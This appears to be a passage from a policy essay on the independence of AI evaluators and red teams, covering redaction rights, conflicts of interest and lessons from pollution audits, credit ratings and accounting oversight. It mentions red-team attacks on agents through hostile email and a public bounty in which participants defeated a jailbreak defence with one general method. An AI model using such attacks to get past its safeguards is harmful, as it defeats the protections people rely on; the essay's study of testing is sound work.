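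The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic gave another reason, that some of its safety information could help malicious actors. Both risks are real, because an evaluator who has seen how a company trains its models knows things that competitors would pay for, and attackers could follow a full account of how to defeat a safeguard.

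Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With new firms, it keeps the right to review and approve reports while they learn how its models work. This gives the company the most control over the evaluators with the least experience of resisting it. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, it usually removes secret details, and evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts. According to one contract Reuters saw, the AI companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without consent, so less restrictive terms were also available.

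The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two companies at once. The ban would protect secrets, but it would also make each team depend on one company for all its access. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so losing access to either would hurt it less than if that company were the only one it evaluated.

Apollo's agreement gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo publishes. If an OpenAI employee told Apollo that engineers had switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo verified it independently, for example from computer logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumors, but it also lets the company stop Apollo from publishing accurate statements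 by OpenAI staff that Apollo can't verify.

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls the freedom to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. Transluce has a similar right and will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If, as Apollo argued, some of the most severe risks may arise inside a company long before it releases a model, this restriction applies where the public could learn the most from embedded access.

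Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to the committee. The committee can compare the published report with the original to see what OpenAI removed. The public has to rely on the committee to make that comparison and to act if the cuts are self-serving.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers often accept such a delay because it protects users. The delay becomes a veto over publication only if the company can extend it indefinitely.

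### What redaction did to METR's reports

These rights can change what appears in a finished report, as METR's dealings with both companies show. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, and disclosed that OpenAI's publication review had led to one material edit. METR had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company responded to one of METR's recommendations. OpenAI considered its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR removed it and said that its conclusions had not changed.

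The cuts were much larger in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

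Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusions. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the kind of bias that affected the professional auditors in the earlier experiment could also affect METR's reading. METR takes no fee, but readers who can't see the evidence must trust that access, friendships and hopes for future work didn't influence how it interpreted that evidence.

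Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards. This would reduce the need to trust evaluators, though it wouldn't help with evidence that really is dangerous to publish.

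### Whether METR has been gentle with Anthropic

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before receiving employee-like access. In March 2026, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026). It also suspected there might be worrying behaviours nobody had yet detected.

In May METR (2026) was harsher about another report, in which Anthropic argued that its models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR said the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic planned to revise the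 report, and METR reviewed both the original and the expected revision but advised readers to use its review of the original.

In November METR reviewed a later Anthropic report on the same subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

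METR pointed out that Anthropic had miscounted a survey, which a tester afraid of losing access would probably not have done. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later, so the public criticism didn't end the relationship. This is some evidence that a tester can be frank without being financially independent in every sense, as long as it can publish.

But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews. The risk may really have been low each time, or METR may find it easier to criticise Anthropic's reasoning than to say publicly that Anthropic's models are too dangerous. We can't tell which from these reviews, because an honest evaluator and a slightly timid one could both have written them. A better test will come when METR's evidence suggests that a model is unsafe and Anthropic wants to keep using it.

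### The Forum's letter and the AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on the same day that Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. Accenture doesn't seem to meet the letter's condition on other business with the company. METR and Transluce seem to come closer to meeting it.

The letter also recommends safeguards against several forms of dependence that a ban on fees would miss. Companies should protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and evaluators' funding should continue even if their findings are unflattering. Evaluators should be able to speak privately to staff and report directly to the board. Companies should embed several organisations with different views and let them publish their disagreements. Companies may redact reports only temporarily, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

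OpenAI has followed the advice about using several organisations, and its agreement with Transluce provides a route to a board committee. Its promise to Apollo not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable also fits the letter's aims. But "intellectual property" is a broad category, and Anthropic could probably have used it to justify most of its redactions to METR's November assessment. Limiting the permitted reasons for redaction helps only if someone other than the company can decide whether a reason applies.

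The Forum's AEF-1 standard turns some of these principles into a checklist that evaluators complete and publish. Under one clause, the company whose system is evaluated must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts, including equity stakes, and state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, another group that evaluates Anthropic's models, have begun using the standard.

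Most of AEF-1's protection against conflicts therefore comes from disclosure. This is much better than a two-page letter that omits the tester's other business. But readers must still decide whether a disclosed tie is serious, and few customers know enough about the AI industry to do so.

### Donors, former colleagues and job offers

Some of the ties Bak-Coleman traces in his first critique of the Forum run through a single person. AIUC's Rajiv Dattani, for example, signed the Forum's letter, is on METR's board, used to be METR's chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. None of this is improper in itself, but organisations that seem separate may share assumptions and friends, so a second evaluator's agreement may be weaker confirmation than it appears.

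Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a similar objection about social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. He also rejects Amodei's comparison with government supervisors who work inside banks, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

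Some people involved with the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first article by directing him to AEF-1. His second article, from December, lists ties that the standard's questions would miss. The employment question covers only people who work for the company at the time of the evaluation, so it would miss someone who left the month before or expects to join the month after. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

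He gives three examples. One evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist accurately recorded no simultaneous employment. A METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI contributed to a report that covered OpenAI, and the checklist didn't mention it. A former OpenAI consultant later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating an OpenAI model.

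The job talks are the most troubling example, because a pending offer gives an evaluator a personal reason to please the company, and refusing fees doesn't prevent this. But Bak-Coleman's source for the case is METR's own published disclosures. METR told readers about the tie, which the checklist question didn't require, but it might have done better still to remove that person from the assessment.

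METR's conflict policy may explain the disclosure. Under the policy, staff should write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test is broader than AEF-1's questions because it can cover friendships, past jobs and offers. Its weakness is that METR applies it to itself, and people tend to see their own friendships as less of a problem than a stranger would.

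A developer's competitors can also influence its testers. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still holds the stake, it could gain from a report that embarrassed OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't by itself rule out the assessment. Bak-Coleman notes that American heart specialists who write medical guidelines treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

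AEF-1 also has no remedy for the conflict created by an evaluator's hope of future access, and one would be hard to write. A rule against future work with the same company would remove the temptation, but it would also waste most of the knowledge the evaluator had accumulated. Relying on donations creates a similar problem. METR's *Updates* reported in August that the organisation had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can do without any one company's goodwill. But it could not easily replace that sum without large donors, who in the AI world often have investments or strong opinions.

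### FrontierMath and a payment disclosed late

Secrecy about a payment can do more damage than the payment itself, as an earlier dispute shows. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. The best models at the time solved about 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported the benchmark's creation.

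OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 launched, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

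No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke that agreement. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. This doesn't prove that the original score was false, because OpenAI may have tested a different version with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But outsiders had little way to judge an impressive result from a company that had paid for the test and seen the answers.

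Epoch's remedy was to prepare a separate set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. This addressed the risk to the result but left the funding in place. A security tester can similarly keep some attacks secret from the client until the test begins, so the client can't pass just by defending against prompts it already knows.

### Terms that matter in an ordinary deployer's contract

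Few ordinary deployers could copy METR's arrangement. Donors may pay to learn whether a frontier model could cause a catastrophe, but they are unlikely to pay for a two-week test of a retailer's refund agent. A commercial red team needs income, and the retailer is the obvious source. Such a test also does not require six people with desks and employee passes.

The right to explain limits on testing is much easier to copy. If the tester asks to attack the agent through email and the retailer refuses, the contract should let the tester say so in any version of the report that a bank or other customer receives. The retailer can still refuse for a good reason and give that reason beside the tester's statement. Without this term, the bank may think the tester never considered email.

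The retailer should be able to redact the report only for a limited list of reasons. It should be able to remove customers' names, passwords and instructions for repeating an attack, but not hide the existence of a serious flaw or lower its severity rating. The tester should be free to state that a cut has changed what a reader can conclude. A time limit on repairs would stop the retailer from delaying the report until the agent has changed and the findings are out of date.

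An unredacted copy should also go to someone who doesn't run the agent, such as the audit committee of the retailer's board. This costs almost nothing and makes it harder for the agent's managers to hide a finding. The tester should disclose other business with the retailer, investments by its competitors, and any job talks between the retailer and the people doing the test. For a small firm, the disclosure might take half a page.

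The fee should cover a stated number of attempts at each important attack, because a tester with a fixed fee and no minimum can save money by stopping early. If the retailer pays for 60 tries at the hostile email and the tester reports 60, the bank can work out how rarely the attack would have to succeed for the test to miss it.

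## Taking the choice of tester away from the client

Better contract terms would still leave the retailer free to pick a lenient red team. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers took a similar choice away from a randomly selected group of factories that had been hiring their own pollution auditors, while the other factories kept the old system. Because the selection was random, the experiment provides stronger evidence than any comparison of companies that chose their own arrangements.

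### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court because industrial waste was pouring into an irrigation canal. In response, the state's High Court ordered certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

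The safeguards were strict on paper, but the regulator rarely did more than glance at the audit reports. It recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Supporters of professional rules want similar powers over AI auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing measurements.

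The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Each plant under the new rules had to use an auditor the researchers had picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the result, from a central pool that the researchers had raised for the study. The fee covered the measurements and a modest profit.

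The new rules also introduced back-checks. Staff from engineering colleges visited plants unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and repeated 20% of the readings at the same spots. Auditors knew how likely a repeat was but not which readings the colleges would choose. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

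The researchers also had the colleges test some of the plants under the old rules, to check what auditors there were reporting. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, most of them just below it. The colleges found that 59% were above it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

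Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore can't have come only from honest auditors volunteering for the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little reason to clean up even when the auditor reported truthfully. An honest red-team report would have a similar weakness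 if nobody made the deployer fix the flaws.

### Which part of the reform worked

Plants under the new rules got all the changes at once because there were too few plants to test each change separately, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. For example, the auditor's fee almost doubled, and some of the improvement may have come from auditors being able to afford the measurements.

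Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings, or accept a bribe from the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known to be lenient would get more work, even with back-checks. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee was too low still couldn't pay for the laboratory.

There is some weaker evidence on individual parts of the new rules. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after allowing for existing trends. Auditors also seemed to report more accurately at plants under the old rules after a recent back-check there. But the researchers didn't randomise either change, so something else may have caused the improvement.

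The Gujarat results therefore support a package in which someone other than the client picks the tester, the fee covers the work, and a second team checks some of it. They provide much less evidence about changing only who pays, and S&P's switch in 1974 is better evidence on that question.

The regulator's leaders approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but needed the High Court's permission, which came in 2015. Plants now pay for their own audits again, with software assigning the auditors at random and the fee fixed. J-PAL says the regulator adopted the tested reforms, but 3ie reported that back-checks were still not in use in 2019 and that officials were reading the audit reports themselves instead. 3ie suggested that back-checks might be missing because of a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Nobody appears to have measured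 whether auditors stay honest under this reduced version of the reforms.

Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the scheme and left their own systems unchanged. Neither state had Gujarat's court order or its supply of certified auditors. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require auditors to be assigned at random. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause refers to audits assigned by the company behind a project. If that clause lets companies choose their own auditors in practice, it could undo much of the reform.

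### Back-checks for an AI agent

A red team's work is harder to repeat than a pollution reading. The regulator had already set the list of pollutants, whereas someone has to decide what to attack in an AI agent. The agent may also change before the test is repeated, so the deployer would need to keep a copy of the tested version, including its tools and instructions.

The second team could rerun attacks that the first team said had failed, which would expose invented results, and look for flaws the first team hadn't reported. Suppose it checks 20% of reports and has a 50% chance of finding a flaw that the first team played down. The chance of exposure is then 10%. In the earlier example, a red-team firm protecting $300,000 in expected income stood to lose $10 million if exposed, so softening a report paid only if the chance of exposure was below 3%. Exposure through a back-check might cost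 the firm less, because no breach has happened and nobody is claiming damages. But even if the loss were $5 million, the threshold would be 6%, and the firm would still do better to report honestly.

Good teams miss flaws, so a single miss wouldn't show that a tester was lenient, but a pattern of misses would be better evidence. Suppose competent teams find half of a certain kind of flaw, and back-checks find 20 such flaws in the systems a tester reported on. An honest tester would have missed 16 or more of them less than 1% of the time. A scheme would therefore have to keep scores over many reports, as the researchers in Gujarat averaged each auditor's errors over many readings.

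### The plan to assign credit rating agencies

American lawmakers tried a similar reform for credit ratings after the financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a plan by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker that covered structured products, such as the mortgage CDOs whose ratings had been far too high. As Dyess (2015) describes in *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*, a new board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would pick the agency that gave each product its first rating. Investors would hold most of the seats, and issuers and rating agencies would have at least one each.

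Issuers would still have paid for the ratings. In *Credit Rating Agencies*, a speech to the Senate, Franken (2013) explained that the board would assign work according to each agency's capacity and expertise, and eventually its record. Unlike a random draw, this would reward accuracy, but it would also give the board decisions worth lobbying over.

Dyess reports that Representative Barney Frank removed the plan during negotiations between the Senate and the House of Representatives because he thought too many questions about its consequences were unanswered. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act replaced it. Under the text in the US Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2014), the SEC had two years to study the subject. It then had to set up an assignment system, using the Senate's design unless it found a better one. But it had to do this only "as the Commission determines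 is necessary or appropriate", which gave it room to do nothing.

The SEC published its study in December 2012, five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC compared an assignment system with two alternatives. One was to pay agencies in new ways, and the other was to change an existing rule that let rival agencies see the data an issuer gave to the agency it had hired. Franken said the study listed the advantages and drawbacks of each option without choosing one. The SEC proposed a public discussion and held it in May 2013.

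S&P's representative argued there that government assignment could create uncertainty and slow markets. Dayen (2013), in *SEC Convenes Foot-Dragging Roundtable on Rating Agency Reform*, mocked such objections as ones the industry makes to every reform. But DBRS, a smaller agency, also told the SEC that central assignment was unnecessary, even though a board might have sent it work that usually went to the big three.

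Anthony Randazzo of the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, thought the scheme was so elaborate that it would have unintended effects, and that more competition would cost less. Ratings got worse when Fitch competed harder for issuers' business, which counts against his case for competition. Randazzo also wanted outside firms to be able to challenge a published rating. S&P's ratings improved after an investor-paid agency began to contradict them, which is closer to this second proposal.

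A more basic problem was that the board would have had few experienced firms to choose from, since three agencies produced about 91% of structured ratings. An agency that is assigned work may also have less reason to improve unless the board measures accuracy well, which can take years with bonds.

The data-sharing rule was a more modest attempt at the same goal. In theory, rivals would use the data to publish unsolicited ratings, which would make the hired agency more careful. By the time of the SEC's study, the rule had produced only one or two such ratings. No one was paying for them, and SEC commissioner Troy Paredes observed that publishing a negative one might not be a good way to win business from issuers. A right to test AI agents could go unused for the same reasons.

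Joffe (2013), in *Mr. Ratings Reformer Goes to Washington*, left the SEC's discussion convinced that the assignment plan would not be adopted. He had worked at Moody's Analytics for more than a decade and didn't support the plan, though he welcomed its aims. The SEC appears not to have adopted an assignment rule. Congress had left the decision to the agency, which wasn't persuaded, and the largest rating firms opposed the change. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the old system produced unreliable information, and the regulator helped design the replacement.

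### A fund, a standards body or a public institute

Three proposals would take the choice of tester away from AI companies. The entries for the standards body assume it would copy FINRA, the private regulator of American brokers, because the body's backers don't appear to have settled these details.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who assigns the tester | Who sets the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment fund | AI developers, through contributions | The fund | The fund, using methods developed with industry, academics and nonprofits |
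| Standards body like FINRA | Member companies, through fees | The body, which would mostly use its own staff | The body, under a government agency's supervision |
| Public institute | Taxpayers | The institute, which mostly uses its own staff | The institute and its government, within the access they can get |

Under a plan that Tech Policy Press published in 2025, each leading developer would be asked to contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund. At the suggested rate of 0.05%, a company that spent $20 billion would contribute $10 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and rotate assessors so that none worked with the same company for too long. Assessors could use a protected channel to report attempts to interfere.

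A pooled fund would depend on very few companies. If five developers contributed equally, any one of them could threaten to withdraw 20% of the fund's income, which is above the usual limits on an auditor's fees from one client. A legal duty to contribute would remove most of this threat. Without one, developers may also wait for each other to contribute first. Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled funding, and is paying its own evaluator in the meantime.

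Developers could also regain influence through the fund's rules. The plan suggests that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding, and that industry help decide who qualifies as an assessor and which methods are allowed. Even a reasonable-sounding rule, such as requiring assessors to have five years' experience and use only established tests, could exclude the people most likely to find a new kind of attack.

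The plan is based on TÜV, a German inspection organisation that grew out of an association of businessmen who wanted to prevent steam boiler explosions. Those businessmen stood to lose their own factories. When an AI model fails, its developer may lose much less than its customers do, so the developer has less reason to want a strict inspector.

The idea of a standards body came from a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report covered in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). American brokers who deal with the public must join FINRA, pay its fees and let its staff examine them. FINRA, which the SEC supervises, can fine or expel them.

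A salaried examiner doesn't lose income after writing a harsh report. FINRA can also risk offending any one firm because it oversees about 3,000. But an AI body might have six members, several of them on its board, and its staff might hope to work for those members later. The largest developers could also favour tests that they already pass and smaller rivals can't afford. If membership were voluntary, a company that expected to fail could leave.

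Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants companies to have a duty to fix what testers find, which would address the problem that limited the clean-up in Gujarat. Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies test each other's models. A rival would have good reason to look hard, but it might exaggerate what it found or use the test to learn trade secrets. Two companies that test each other every year might also start exchanging mild reports.

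Public institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, take no money from developers. But a government courting investment from an AI company may not welcome a harsh report on that company's models, and an institute's staff can leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they test. A law that guaranteed access to unreleased models would end an institute's need for developers' cooperation, but it wouldn't remove these pressures.

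The three schemes mainly concern frontier developers. A retailer whose agent runs on a tested model would benefit a little, because the developer might fix some weaknesses that the test found, but nobody would have examined the retailer's refund tool.

### Testing that no client commissions

Anyone can type an attack into a public chatbot, so some testing needs neither a client nor a fund. The researcher may still be taking a legal risk, because accessing a computer without authorisation can be a crime in the United States. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a company can still sue a researcher or close their account. It is also unclear whether "security research" includes testing a chatbot for discrimination or dangerous advice.

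In 2024 more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. Such a promise needs conditions, for example that testers use their own accounts, stop if they reach another person's data, and give the company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. The company also shouldn't be the only judge of good faith, because it could then withdraw protection from anyone who embarrassed it.

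Legal protection doesn't give researchers access. An outsider can send the refund agent a hostile email, but can't see its logs or instructions, and a successful attack would take real money from the retailer. The retailer could solve this with a public test copy that pays imaginary refunds, but outsiders still couldn't test agents that work only inside a company.

Uninvited researchers also choose their own targets. They may prefer famous products, where a discovery attracts attention, and ignore thousands of ordinary agents. An agent with no public reports against it may be secure, or it may be that nobody has tried to attack it.

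Shared disclosure can make each discovery more useful. If 500 retailers buy the same agent from one supplier, a researcher who reports a flaw to one of them may protect only that one. A central reporting office could warn the supplier, the developer of the underlying model and all 500 retailers. Public catalogues already assign a number to each known flaw in ordinary software, so that companies can check whether it affects them. AI flaws fit this system less well because they are harder to reproduce. The office would also have to keep details secret while companies made repairs, so that attackers couldn't use them.

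In a bug bounty, a company invites people to attack its system and pays them for each valid flaw they find. This reverses one of the incentives of a commissioned test, since participants earn more by finding problems, and those who displease the company can work on another company's bounty. But the company still pays, and it sets the scope, decides which flaws count and may forbid publication. When OpenAI opened a bounty programme in 2023, it offered up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws but excluded prompts that made its models break their own rules. It later ran separate programmes that paid for some of these.

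Anthropic's experience suggests that opening a test to more people can change the result. It offered rewards to anyone who could find a single method that defeated a new defence against dangerous chemical and biological questions. In the first programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version to the public, and within a week four participants had beaten every level, one with a single general method. The two versions differed, so the larger crowd may not be the only reason. Anthropic published the result, but a company less interested in the research might not have.

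Most deployers couldn't attract that many skilled people. Suppose a retailer offers $5,000 for a critical flaw, and a skilled hunter has a 10% chance of finding one in 40 hours. The hunter can expect to earn $500, or $12.50 an hour, and will probably go elsewhere. The retailer can then truthfully tell a bank that its bounty programme has received no critical reports.

### Schemes that could cover thousands of deployers

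Public institutes are too small to test every deployer's agent. If Britain's institute spent its whole £66 million annual budget on tests that cost £25,000 each, it could run 2,640 a year. It could contribute more by back-checking a sample of other testers' work.

Assignment on the Gujarat model would be easier to expand, because software can pick testers at random and deployers can pay a set price. Suppose 5,000 deployers each need one $30,000 test a year, and each test takes two people two weeks. The tests would cost $150 million a year and require 500 testers, each working 40 weeks. Back-checking one test in five at the same price would add $30 million, or $6,000 per deployer, and require another 100 testers.

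A cheaper scheme might back-check only one test in 20, at a cost of $1,500 per deployer. If the second team again had a 50% chance of finding a flaw that the first had played down, the chance of exposure would be 2.5%. In the earlier example, that is just low enough to make softening a report profitable. The organisers would have to impose larger penalties or aim the back-checks at testers whose results looked suspiciously good.

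A relying party could start a scheme like this without a new law. A bank could tell its software suppliers that it accepts only tests by firms on its list, draw a firm at random from those with the right skills, and pay it from a fixed fee collected from the supplier. The supplier could still hire someone else to test for its own use. If ten banks shared the list and agreed on a minimum scope, one test could satisfy all ten, and a supplier would find it harder to refuse. The people who run the draw should not be the ones who want to buy the software.

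Very small deployers would need something cheaper. A shop that makes $10,000 a year from its chatbot won't pay $30,000 to have it tested. But if 500 shops rent the same agent, its supplier could pay for one assigned test, which would cost $60 per shop. Each shop would then need only a short check of the settings it had changed, such as its refund limit or the documents the agent can read.

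## Rules for testers the client still chooses and pays

Random assignment needs someone to run the draw, and most deployers will probably keep hiring their own testers for now. American lawmakers faced a similar situation after Enron. They let companies keep paying their own auditors, but changed who hires the auditor, what else the auditor may sell to the client, and who inspects the audits.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

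Before 2002, the executives of an American company often had the most influence over which firm audited its accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the audit committee of the board responsibility for that choice at listed companies. The committee appoints the auditor, oversees its work and sets its fee, which the company still pays. Committee members must be directors who take no consulting fees from the company.

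The act also bars auditors from selling some other services to companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial computer systems. They can still sell tax advice if the committee approves. The partner who leads the audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, though the firm can stay for decades. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm in the past year.

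Finally, the act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through compulsory fees, so an audit firm can't withhold payment. An audit firm also can't choose its inspector, whereas firms in SOC 2 peer reviews generally do.

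Most of these rules took effect for every listed company at about the same time, so researchers have struggled to separate their effects. Executives may have kept some influence over the choice of auditor, since Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues found that companies still tended to hire audit firms where their executives had once worked. A deployer that moves the hiring of its red team to another department could have the same problem if the head of product still suggests the candidates.

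### What inspection achieved

Inspection is easier to study because some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms in their countries. As a result, some foreign companies listed in the United States had auditors the PCAOB could inspect, while others had auditors it couldn't. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared the two groups. Clients chose and paid their auditors in both.

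Before inspections began, auditors open to inspection showed no observable difference from other auditors. Afterwards, they warned more often that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. These differences appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

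Governments didn't decide at random whether to admit inspectors, so something else about those countries may have changed at the same time. One of the measures, whether the auditor warned about the client's survival, is also doubtful. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia found that audits with this warning had more deficiencies in the PCAOB's inspection records, possibly because some auditors use the warning to protect themselves instead of doing more work. The results on control weaknesses and manipulated profits don't depend on that measure.

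DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, report that when inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm went on to issue more unfavourable opinions on clients' controls. Some of these opinions went to clients whose accounts for the same period later proved to be wrong, so the auditors weren't just becoming harsher with everyone. Their fees also rose, probably because they were doing more work.

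The deficiencies in the study showed that an auditor had tested badly or had misjudged how much a weakness mattered. None showed that an auditor had overlooked a weakness. An inspector of AI red teams could likewise read the attack logs to see whether the team tried the hostile email 60 times or twice, without having to find a flaw that the team had missed.

DeFond and Lennox also mention interviews in which auditors said their clients took little interest in inspection reports. Inspection still seems to have changed the auditors' work. That is encouraging for AI testing, where many relying parties may never read the report closely enough to reward a careful tester.

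Inspection loses much of its value if the firm knows which files the inspectors will open. Compliance Week's *All PCAOB articles* lists reports on a leak that gave KPMG advance knowledge of its inspections. Both KPMG and the PCAOB dismissed staff afterward. The back-checks in Gujarat avoided this problem because auditors couldn't predict them.

### Changing the partner or the firm

Testers who know they will soon be replaced have less to gain from pleasing the client, and may worry about what their successor will find. In China, where the law requires audit partners to rotate, Lennox, Wu and Zhang found that auditors demanded more corrections to clients' accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. This suggests both the approaching handover and the fresh look helped.

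The evidence for replacing the whole firm is weaker. Geiger and Raghunandan studied American companies that went bankrupt and found that auditors new to the client were more likely to have given no warning. In Spain, which used to require companies to change audit firms, Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues found no sign that the rule led to more warnings about struggling clients. A new firm is less familiar with the client's managers, but it also knows less about the business. EU law now generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with extensions in some countries, while American law requires them to change only the partner.

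An AI agent changes faster than a company's accounts, so a red team's knowledge of it may go out of date sooner than an auditor's, and the client may lose less by replacing the team. A new team also brings different attacks. The retailer could keep one firm for two years and then hire another, with the first firm handing over its logs so that the second can rerun the old attacks. Nobody appears to have tested whether changing firms this way produces more candid reports.

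### Bank tests that a regulator oversees

Large financial companies in Britain and the EU must sometimes let a red team attack their live systems while a regulator watches. The company hires and pays the testers, but it can't set the scope alone or keep the results to itself.

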